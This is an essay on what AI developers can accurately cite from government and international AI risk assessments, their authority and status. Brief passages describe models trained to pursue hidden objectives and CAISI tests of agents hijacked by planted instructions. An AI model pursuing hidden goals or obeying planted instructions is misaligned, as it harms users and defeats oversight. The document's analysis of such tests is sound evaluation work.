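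Even if every gap in the table were filled, a developer would not know how much risk is acceptable. In the risk management section, Bengio and colleagues call it "challenging" to set appropriate thresholds, especially for risks with wide effects on society. They add that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. They describe what companies and regulators do about this, but recommendations are outside the report's scope.

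Some readers find recommendations in the report anyway. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, covered the new edition under the headline *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* and wrote that it "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. The report's wording encourages this reading. A heading in its executive summary calls layered approaches "more robust", and the cyberattack section concludes that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance" between restricting attackers and helping defenders. A developer can cite such lines as the writers' view of the evidence but should not present them as official instructions.

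### How governments and researchers have received it

Panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries. In January 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent the first edition to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Australia has given both editions a page on a government website. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* names the country's panel representative and reviewers. It also says that because progress to 2030 is so uncertain, there is a "further need for developers, researchers and policy makers to adopt appropriate risk management practices". A company that wants to quote a government calling on developers to act should cite Australia, since Bengio and colleagues make no such call.

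The UK government intended the first edition to inform the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second was meant to inform the India AI Impact Summit a year later. The British and Indian ministers who welcomed the second edition emphasised different things. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), India's Ashwini Vaishnaw highlighted model evaluations and capability thresholds, called risk management frameworks "still immature", and linked safety to fair access to computing power and data. The UK's Kanishka Narayan emphasised public trust, which he thought AI needed to improve services and create jobs. Both could welcome the report without agreeing on what to do next. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the India summit, though he hoped it would help countries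 coordinate informally.

Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on the blog Inside Privacy, called the edition a useful resource for in-house counsel and product teams and said its evidence was likely to become a reference point for several regulatory initiatives. Regulation has already influenced the report. Bengio and colleagues cite the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as an example of formal criteria for accepting risk, so a European regulator that cited them on this point would gain little independent support, because it would partly be citing the EU's own code.

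Much of the praise comes from people who helped produce the report. In his foreword, Bengio calls it "the most rigorous assessment" of AI capabilities, risks and risk management available. Susan Leavy, one of the senior advisers, was more cautious in the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). For her, the main lesson was that capabilities are rising rapidly while "we don't really understand the effects and the risks" of handing mental tasks to AI and using it for company. Liu and Yuan, who are not listed among the contributors, call the edition "another comprehensive summary document", which is a fair description of its purpose and a more modest claim than Bengio's.

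Bengio also told Transformer that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. None of the eight risk sections focuses on either use, so a developer worried about them would need another source. He answered some of the interview questions as chair and others as an individual researcher. Speaking in yet another role about the UN panel's report, he warned that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Anyone who quotes him to support a threat model should therefore check whether the safety report contains the same claim.

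### Whether a synthesis can serve as a baseline

For a developer that wants to start from the same description of the risks as foreign competitors and regulators, the International AI Safety Report offers more common ground than any other document in this group. The UK's 2023 paper and the DHS report each come from a single government. The safety report had advisers from 29 countries, including China, and several of the leading American companies read it in draft. No government could veto a finding, and anyone can check the findings through the numbered references. The UN panel also draws its members from every region, but its report is much shorter and broader, while the safety report has a detailed section on each of its eight risks.

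The International AI Safety Report also has to record disagreement among experts. If it shows them divided over a danger, a company with a commercial interest in playing that danger down can't honestly claim that experts have dismissed it.

However, that same duty is the main reason to doubt that a synthesis can be a baseline. A baseline is useful because a developer has to explain its departures, and a company cannot depart from a text that includes both sides of a dispute. For example, researchers have tampered with models by training them to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an attacker could do this in practice. Some researchers expect the danger to grow as models improve, because hidden objectives could become harder to detect, while others expect security measures to be enough. One company could cite the more optimistic researchers and leave tampering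 out of its threat model, while a competitor cites the others and tests for it. Both would be consistent with the report, so the first company would not have to explain its decision. The same problem arises with biological weapons, where experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise.

Better editing would not solve this. The chair can decide the wording, but the founding rules forbid him to present an unresolved dispute as settled or to recommend a policy. A developer has to decide, before researchers agree, which attackers to plan for, what its tests will measure and when to delay a release.

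I find this objection convincing for disputed forecasts and for thresholds, but it doesn't apply to the whole report. Bengio and colleagues state plainly that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their operations, and that attackers can avoid a provider's monitoring by running capable open-weight models themselves. A company whose threat model assumed otherwise would contradict the report, and readers could ask the company for its evidence.

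Disputed points in the report can also serve as a baseline if developers accept an additional rule. Where the report records two views, a developer must either prepare for the more dangerous possibility or explain why it rejects that view and what evidence would change its mind. For tampering, the developer would look for hidden objectives in its own models or show why its controls on access to training make the search unnecessary. The report contains no such rule, so a company would have to adopt it voluntarily or a regulator impose it.

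## How much official authority a document carries

For most of the documents in this group, no government has agreed to the text, which is often stated in a disclaimer near the front. A developer that cites one of them can still seem to have a government's support.

A document's standing depends on how far a government has committed itself to the contents. From weakest to strongest, there are five possibilities:

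1. A government commissions the document from independent experts, who decide what goes in it.
2. A government department publishes it but states that it is not policy.
3. An agency issues it as its own assessment.
4. Governments approve the text line by line.
5. A law makes it binding.

A quick way to judge a document's official authority is to ask who would have to admit a mistake if a finding proved wrong. For an independent report, it would be the chair and the writers, and for an agency's assessment, the agency. If governments had approved the sentence, they would share the blame. This test doesn't work for binding documents, because developers must comply with even a mistaken one until the law changes.

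This scale does not measure accuracy. Independent scientists may understand AI models better than a ministry does, and their independence is one reason to believe them.

### Where the documents stand

The UK government put its name on the 2023 discussion paper, but wrote in the acknowledgements that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). It added that the paper does not represent the views of the eight outside reviewers, who "only provided comments for consideration". In the introduction, however, the government says it "believes more research into AI risk is needed". A developer could fairly cite the paper as evidence that the government wants more research, but not as its position on any particular danger.

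Officials wrote the paper, so it carries more official authority than a report by independent experts. Annex B's authority is harder to determine, because officials graded their judgements as an agency would but released it as an annex to a paper that the government had said was not policy. Annex B can accurately be called "a UK government assessment" but not "UK policy".

The NCSC issues its cyber assessments as its own judgements, so a developer can write "the NCSC assesses that" and attribute the judgement to an official body. The DHS report is also an agency's own work. Neither agency was instructing companies. The two versions of NIST AI 800-1 also came from a government body, but as drafts of voluntary guidance.

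The International AI Safety Report belongs at the bottom of the scale, although it looks more official. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (DSIT, 2024), a number in its research series, but according to its disclaimer, it "does not represent" the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Some governments may agree with parts of the report under the new wording, but it doesn't identify them, so a developer still can't claim any government's agreement.

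The disclaimer also covers Bengio, so a developer shouldn't introduce one of the report's findings with "Bengio believes", even though he has "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page about the first full edition, makes the stronger claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This goes too far, because the same page describes a review with "valuable input" from industry leaders, and government nominees also commented on drafts. It would be more accurate to say that neither companies nor governments controlled the content.

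That page also labels the publication as withdrawn, but only because the report moved to its own website. Anyone checking a document's standing should therefore read the explanation under such a label before concluding that a government has changed its position.

### The UN panel's mandate

The UN scientific panel has a stronger mandate than the International AI Safety Report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus, then appointed its members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General drew up after more than 2,600 people applied. No more than two members can share a nationality, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest.

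That mandate does not extend to the panel's conclusions. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel cannot set or enforce rules. According to its disclaimer, the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 "does not represent the views of the United Nations" or the official views of any government. Members serve in a personal capacity and claim "a broad consensus" among themselves, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A developer therefore can't attribute a finding to the UN, to the US government on the grounds that two members are American, or to the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

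Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, made the report sound more authoritative than this when he said in a UN press release that the realities it describes were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". No government has agreed to the text, so governments can set its findings aside. "Independently verified" also overstates the panel's job, which is to synthesise and analyse existing research. Gill also has a stake in the project because he helps coordinate the panel's secretariat.

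Governments influenced the report by limiting the panel's mandate to the non-military domain, so a developer that sells to armed forces needs another source for military risks.

### The American refusal in 2026

The United States took part in the first International AI Safety Report through its Department of Commerce. The original US nominee was Saif M. Khan, a senior adviser to the commerce secretary, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump returned to office, so almost all of the work was done under President Biden.

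The new US administration did not leave the *International AI Safety Report* panel immediately. The panel list that the UK government updated in July 2025 still includes Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Commerce Department.

By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list of backers, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to support the second edition. He said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one, and that wider agreement among countries would have been better. The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked about the decision, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the content or was avoiding international commitments in general. In January it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

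The UK government's published rules for the first report include no step at which a government signs or endorses anything. A country takes part only by nominating someone to the advisory panel. Some coverage nevertheless made the other countries' support sound like a treaty. TIME's *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*, a newsletter that summarised the magazine's own reporting, described the report as "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations", including China. Whatever American officials declined to sign, the visible result is that the number of nominating countries fell from 30 to 29.

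The nominees also had very different jobs. In July 2025 the UK's nominee was the chief scientific adviser of a government department, while China's was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. Kitano can comment on a draft but can't commit the Japanese government to it. Australia and the Philippines were listed before they had nominated anyone.

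It is wrong to describe the International AI Safety Report as "backed by 30 countries", mainly because the countries did not back the text. Also, the total exceeds 30 only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are counted. The press release from the Office of the Chair more carefully describes the report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" of nominees, though even this is a little strong for a panel that gave only technical feedback.

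The American refusal left the report's standing on the scale unchanged, because no government had endorsed the text. Researchers at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon helped write the report, and several US companies reviewed the draft. But the refusal removed a political reason for American developers to treat the report as common ground with their own government.

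The United States still attends international discussions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it took part at working level in the July 2026 Geneva meeting where the UN panel presented its findings. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, while the EU's representative emphasised the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

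### What line-by-line approval adds and what it costs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gets full government approval for its summaries for policymakers. Scientists draft each summary, and government delegates go through it line by line until they agree on the wording. They accept the much longer underlying report without negotiating each sentence, so the summary and the chapters have different standing. A government that later disputes a statement in the summary is contradicting a text that governments approved together.

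For the International AI Safety Report, the UK government borrowed the IPCC's emphasis on objectivity and transparency but left out line-by-line approval.

Getting governments to approve a report takes time. The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, although scientific work accounted for much of that. The UN's AI panel, which did not have to negotiate its text with governments, first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. Delay matters more in AI than in climate science. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly three- to eightfold during a year of negotiation.

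Negotiation could also make the text less candid. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". It also reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If governments had to agree on every line, delegates from both countries could demand changes to the warning, or object to the International AI Safety Report's finding that state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. Vaguer wording might win everyone's agreement but leave developers with less to test.

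One way to deal with this trade-off is to produce two kinds of assessment, as Pouget and Dennis (2024) propose in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI governance initiative. According to the summary in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, accepting a slower process. A separate organisation would use academic expertise to assess the extreme risks of powerful AI on shorter timelines, and feed its work into the UN's.

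The UN panel is closer to the faster half of that proposal. Its members wrote independently and published within months, and governments discussed the results at a separate meeting. The advisory council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed would have given governments more control. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, but they have not done this for any of the AI assessments in this group.

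If the United States, China and the EU all approved a statement about a danger, a company would find it very hard to call that danger speculative. Negotiators would probably also have removed the weakest claims from the document. But they might also remove severe risks that experts still dispute, and developers need to test for those before the dispute is settled. A government-approved document would therefore be more useful for establishing which risks developers can't reasonably deny than for deciding everything they should test.

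### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is much closer to a statement of official thinking than the International AI Safety Report is. Chinese technical bodies drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released it in September 2025. It covers risks within the technology, risks in its use and wider effects on society. The dangers it lists include the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

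The framework's authority is closest to that of an agency's own assessment, because it is not a law. In practice it may carry more weight than a comparable British document, because the regulator that guided it also writes and enforces binding rules for AI services. A company operating in China has good reason to read it as a sign of what the regulator may require next.

Because the framework was produced under state direction, it is good evidence of what the regulator considers important, but it can't show what Chinese scientists would have written independently. By contrast, Yi Zeng, in his role in the International AI Safety Report, and the two Chinese members of the UN panel contributed expertise without committing Beijing to anything. A developer that wants to claim agreement between Chinese and Western authorities would have to compare the framework with another government's document,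 because Chinese participation in an international panel doesn't establish official agreement.

### What a developer may claim

An accurate citation names the body responsible for the text and gives its date. The following table compares wording that each document can support with wording that is too strong.

| Document | Accurate wording | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | "UK officials described this risk in a 2023 discussion paper" | "UK policy recognises this risk" |
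| NCSC assessment, May 2025 | "The NCSC assessed in May 2025 that this was highly likely" | "The UK government requires us to test for this" |
| DHS report, 2024 | "A DHS office reported this concern to the president in 2024" | "The US government holds this view" |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | "We followed NIST's voluntary draft of January 2025" | "We comply with a NIST standard" |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | "Independent experts reported this after nominees from 29 countries had commented on a draft" | "Thirty governments agree on this" |
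| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | "A scientific panel appointed by the UN General Assembly reported this" | "The UN has found this" |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | "A framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator lists this risk" | "Chinese law requires us to address this risk" |

The developer's wording also has to match the part of the document it used. For example, a company that takes a list of attack stages from the International AI Safety Report has borrowed a way to organise its tests. Bengio and colleagues have not reviewed those tests, and citing the report does not suggest that they would approve of the results.

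A document's limited official authority is a poor reason to rely on some sections and dismiss others. Suppose a developer cites the International AI Safety Report to justify testing its models for biological weapons risks, then dismisses the section on loss of control because no government approved it. The section on biological weapons also lacks government approval, so the developer would need a different reason, based on the evidence about loss of control or on the design of its own model.

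## Whether US federal guidance is still in force

The main American documents in this group stem from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it by signing another.

Besides the DHS report and NIST's guidelines for developers, Biden's order called for a generative AI companion to NIST's general AI risk framework and a national security memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024. The order also directly required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results.

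The revocation ended the companies' duty to report and the agencies' duty to finish their tasks under the order, but it did not by itself withdraw anything agencies had already published. Trump used a single order, number 14148, to cancel 78 of Biden's directives, according to the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The statement of purpose in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". Trump confirmed the revocation of the AI order to Congress on 17 March 2025, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

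The revocation did not immediately stop NIST's work on AI 800-1. The agency released the second draft five days before Trump revoked the order, updated the draft's web page on 4 February, and kept the comment period open until 15 March, nearly eight weeks after the revocation.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, threatened the published documents more directly. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. A document could therefore survive the revocation and still be withdrawn after the review, so each document's status needs to be checked separately.

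### The condition of each document

Four labels cover most cases. A document is in force if it is final and the agency still offers it as guidance, even if following it is voluntary. It is superseded if something newer has replaced it, and unfinished if it was never finalized. It is archived if it is complete and still on record, but no agency is required to keep it updated.

The DHS report on CBRN threats is archived. The order asked for one report, which DHS had completed nine months before the revocation, so there was no unfinished work to cancel. However, agencies no longer have the order as a reason to act on the report's recommendations. It is less clear what has happened to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wrote the report. DHS still takes part in federal work on dangerous AI capabilities through a taskforce called TRAINS, which CAISI chairs. The membership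 list in a NIST presentation (2026) names DHS, "including CISA", its cybersecurity agency, but not the office. This doesn't prove that the office has closed, but a developer with questions about the report should start with the department.

AI 800-1 is unfinished. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of comments in March 2025. A year later, NIST told its advisory committee about three newer publications in the same series and two more forthcoming sets of guidelines, but did not mention AI 800-1. On 4 June 2026, NIST's list of the centre's news still showed only the drafts of AI 800-1.

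The newer publications cover other subjects, so they do not replace AI 800-1. AI 800-2, which NIST presented as a draft, is about running automated benchmark tests. AI 800-3 is about the statistics of evaluation, and AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after release.

Secondary sources can make the draft seem more active than it is. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the draft as "an active and current initiative" in a note dated March 2026, but that status is as of August 2025.

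There is a stronger case that NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is still in force. According to Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST issued the final version on 26 July 2024, the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1. The profile is a voluntary companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Trump administration has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework, and in March 2026 NIST still listed the revised version as forthcoming. The profile's twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and information integrity, so those parts may change if NIST extends the revision to the profile. The administration's instruction does not mention the profile's sections on CBRN information and information security.

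NIST also finalised a guide to secure software development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can use it to protect the process of building a model, but it would not help them identify who might misuse the finished product.

The status of the October 2024 memorandum is the least clear. It is a separate presidential directive, so cancelling Executive Order 14110 did not cancel it. However, Trump also told his national security adviser to list more Biden-era directives for rescission. Presidents can keep national security directives secret, so a lack of public notice doesn't show that the memorandum is still in force. One of its main provisions for developers, which made the US AI Safety Institute companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, has certainly been overtaken, because the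 commerce secretary has given that role to the institute's successor.

| Document | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Revoked | Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025 |
| DHS report on AI and CBRN threats, April 2024 | Archived | DHS completed the one report that the order required |
| NIST AI 600-1, generative AI profile, July 2024 | In force, voluntary | NIST issued it as final, but is revising the framework it accompanies |
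| NIST SP 800-218A, secure development, July 2024 | In force, voluntary | NIST issued it as final |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Unconfirmed, and superseded on testing | The revocation did not cover it, but a newer instruction assigns the testing role |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025 | Unfinished | NIST listed no final version as of June 2026 |

### What took the order's place

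Executive Order 14179 also called for a plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommends more than 90 policy actions, over 25 of which name NIST. Several concern testing and call for NIST to develop the science of evaluating AI models, maintain a set of national security evaluations, and examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

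Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already re-established the US AI Safety Institute, the body responsible for much of this work, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST, he directed it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. By March 2026, its stated focus areas were AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and protection of that AI from adversaries.

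The testing continued under the new name. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI renegotiated to fit its new instructions.

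The public can see less of this work than before. CAISI published assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro that it carried out in April 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed details of the new testing agreements from its website that May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in August members of Congress began asking why. The evaluations may still help officials and the companies that receive the results, but no one else can use them as a baseline unless they are published.

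The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), he signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Anyone looking for current federal guidance now has to search for both terms and for three names of what is essentially one organisation.

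### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the terminology order, Trump also signed an accord with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the companies agreed to assess their models' risks, monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, and let outsiders review them. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

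The White House added deadlines after a meeting with the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has put these measures in place, but the companies still write the internal standards themselves.

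On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. It has 120 days to report on risks and the federal government's role, although the deadline can be extended. Officials cited in the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* said the force would leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risk.

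According to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*, the task force decided at its first meeting to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity, biosafety, and control over AI models and accountability for them. The task force also plans procedures for laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or regulations at the meeting.

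The administration has been drawing CAISSI closer to the White House. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, two former officials had told AP that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

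### Threats that a developer can take from the newer texts

The new texts contain very little that a developer could turn directly into a threat model. The Action Plan says that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of CBRN and explosive weapons, but it doesn't describe an attacker's skill or the steps of an attack. A developer could take a list of domains from it, but would learn more about attackers from the NCSC's assessments.

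CAISI's work on agent hijacking is more specific. An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, and an attacker can hijack one with the kind of hidden instructions the NCSC described. According to the NIST presentation, CAISI built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with realistic files, and tested whether agents working there would follow planted instructions. It also built a program that tries many attacks and develops the most successful ones, to measure how much effort an attacker would need. NIST's reason was that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

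A developer could copy that design, including the assumption that the attacker keeps adjusting the attack. The presentation describes the point of entry and a way to measure difficulty, but the developer would still need to decide who the attacker is, how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do.

The DeepSeek assessments can instead supply the comparison for a claim of low marginal risk, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. CAISI's assessment provides outside evidence of what such a model can do, but it doesn't show what a malicious user would do with it.

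The accord's signatories promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This can happen without anyone intending harm, but NIST left accidental harms out of its draft AI 800-1. A company that signed the accord and built its threat model only from that draft would therefore miss a danger it had publicly promised to work to prevent.

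The task force is to examine areas including energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. For now, developers can consider these sectors when listing possible targets. The task force's report could become a federal baseline if the public version describes attackers, methods and consequences. Until it is published, the unfinished AI 800-1 draft offers more help with threat modelling than any of these replacements.

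### The arguments over the change

The administration mainly argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading would make it easier to deal with the dangers. Trump believes that strict regulation would weaken the country's position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI laboratories to take responsibility for solutions, and has called some industry leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist (Bloomberg, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). At the launch of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

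Some of this can reasonably be defended. Companies know their own systems best, and detailed rules can go out of date while officials are still writing them. Some observers told AP that a closer connection to the White House could also give CAISSI more influence and money. Kratsios told a House committee that the centre would benefit from more resources.

Critics mainly worry about independence. Some told AP that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

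The centre's recent history supports at least some of these concerns. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading it. His successor resigned within months, and the centre had no permanent leader in November. Transformer also reported that CAISI played only a minor part in the administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though the centre's staff appear to have tested a model days before the company took it offline. Developers and federal officials are not legally required to follow the centre's advice.

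Limited funding also constrains CAISI. AP reported that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 because it included part of a $10 million loan, and put British funding at almost six times that. A bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year passed the House science committee unanimously in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

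Competition with China is a stronger argument against regulation than against publishing. A public description of threats doesn't delay a model's release, and it saves each developer from working out the same list alone. The government may have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but these would not normally justify withholding every finding.

### Citing a document after its mandate has gone

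Whether a lost mandate matters depends on what the developer uses the document for. The revocation hasn't made AI 800-1's list of attackers less complete or its testing procedures less sound, so a company can still draw on them. But the revocation and the draft's unfinished status both greatly weaken any claim that it shows what the US government currently expects.

A good citation therefore names the body that issued the document, under the name it had at the time, along with the date and version. It says what has happened to the mandate and when the developer last checked. It also gives a reason for using the document that doesn't depend on the mandate. For AI 800-1, a developer could write:

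We took our list of attackers from the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, which the US AI Safety Institute published in January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it that month, and NIST had not issued a final version when we last checked, in June 2026. We use the draft because it links each attacker to a task and a harm that we can test.

The developer should also keep a copy of the document, because an agency can remove a web page without formally withdrawing what was on it. If NIST publishes a final version, the developer should compare it with the draft and explain any part of the old text that it still uses.

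## What secrecy takes out of the public version

Even a document that is still in force may lack the findings a developer most needs. Officials and researchers remove some findings before publication because they are classified or because they are information hazards, which would help an attacker whether or not a government has classified them.

### What each reason removes

Governments classify information when disclosing it could damage national security, and only people with the right clearance may legally see it. In threat assessments, classification often protects sources. If officials published that a particular group had asked a chatbot about nerve agents, the group could work out that somebody was reading its messages. Classification also protects what a state knows about weapons. US law has a category called restricted data, which includes information on the design and manufacture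 of nuclear weapons.

Information can be hazardous even if no government has classified it. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 defines information hazards as "knowledge that could cause harm simply by existing or being disclosed". A university laboratory could create one by finding out where most amateurs fail and how an AI model gets them past that point. The researchers would often have to decide for themselves how much to publish.

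Suppose a government knows that a group with two trained chemists is trying to make a nerve agent. The group keeps failing at one stage of production, and an AI model solves that problem in three out of ten attempts. The government might publish only that AI could lower barriers for malicious actors. Classification has removed the group, its intentions and its skill, while concern about information hazards has removed the production stage and the model's success rate. A developer who reads only the public sentence might test whether novices can get basic instructions from a model, but not whether it can solve a trained chemist's problem.

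Vague wording doesn't prove that secret evidence exists, though. Officials may write the same sentence whether they have detailed intelligence or are guessing, and either could explain the gaps in the UK and DHS threat assessments.

### The intelligence behind the UK's 2023 paper

The UK government announced in October 2023 that its publication on frontier AI drew on "various sources, including UK intelligence assessments". It repeated this only for Annex B, one of the publication's three parts. It didn't link intelligence to any particular finding, so readers can't tell from the announcement which sentences rest on secret reporting.

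Annex B includes the judgement that terrorists could use generative AI for weapons development. If an intelligence agency had seen a group try this, developers should plan for an attacker with that group's skills, but they would have no particular attacker to plan for if officials had only reasoned that somebody might try it.

The officials also used public research, which developers can read themselves. The officials' work gives developers new evidence mainly where it draws on intelligence, and those passages are hard to identify.

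Intelligence such as intercepted messages can reveal what attackers want and what they have tried, but it is a poor way to measure what a new model can do. A developer could therefore give officials' statements about attackers some extra weight, and check their statements about AI capabilities against public tests. Officials could help by marking the judgements that draw on intelligence. Marking a broad judgement about criminals or terrorists would reveal very little about the source.

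### Evidence that researchers withhold or never produce

The International AI Safety Report depends on what others can publish. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that data on biological and chemical risks is "often classified", particularly when it concerns how states use AI. Evaluators also report their test results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive.

Some of the evidence doesn't exist. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development, or publish their results, risk inadvertently violating national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The problem is greatest for uplift studies of real tasks, so researchers often test similar but harmless ones, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. A developer then has to estimate how much of the AI's help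 would carry over to a dangerous pathogen, which is harder to obtain and handle.

Withholding results can also bias the published research. If evaluators publish reassuring findings and hold back alarming ones, a synthesis of the public studies will make AI look safer than it is, and readers of those studies alone cannot tell whether this has happened.

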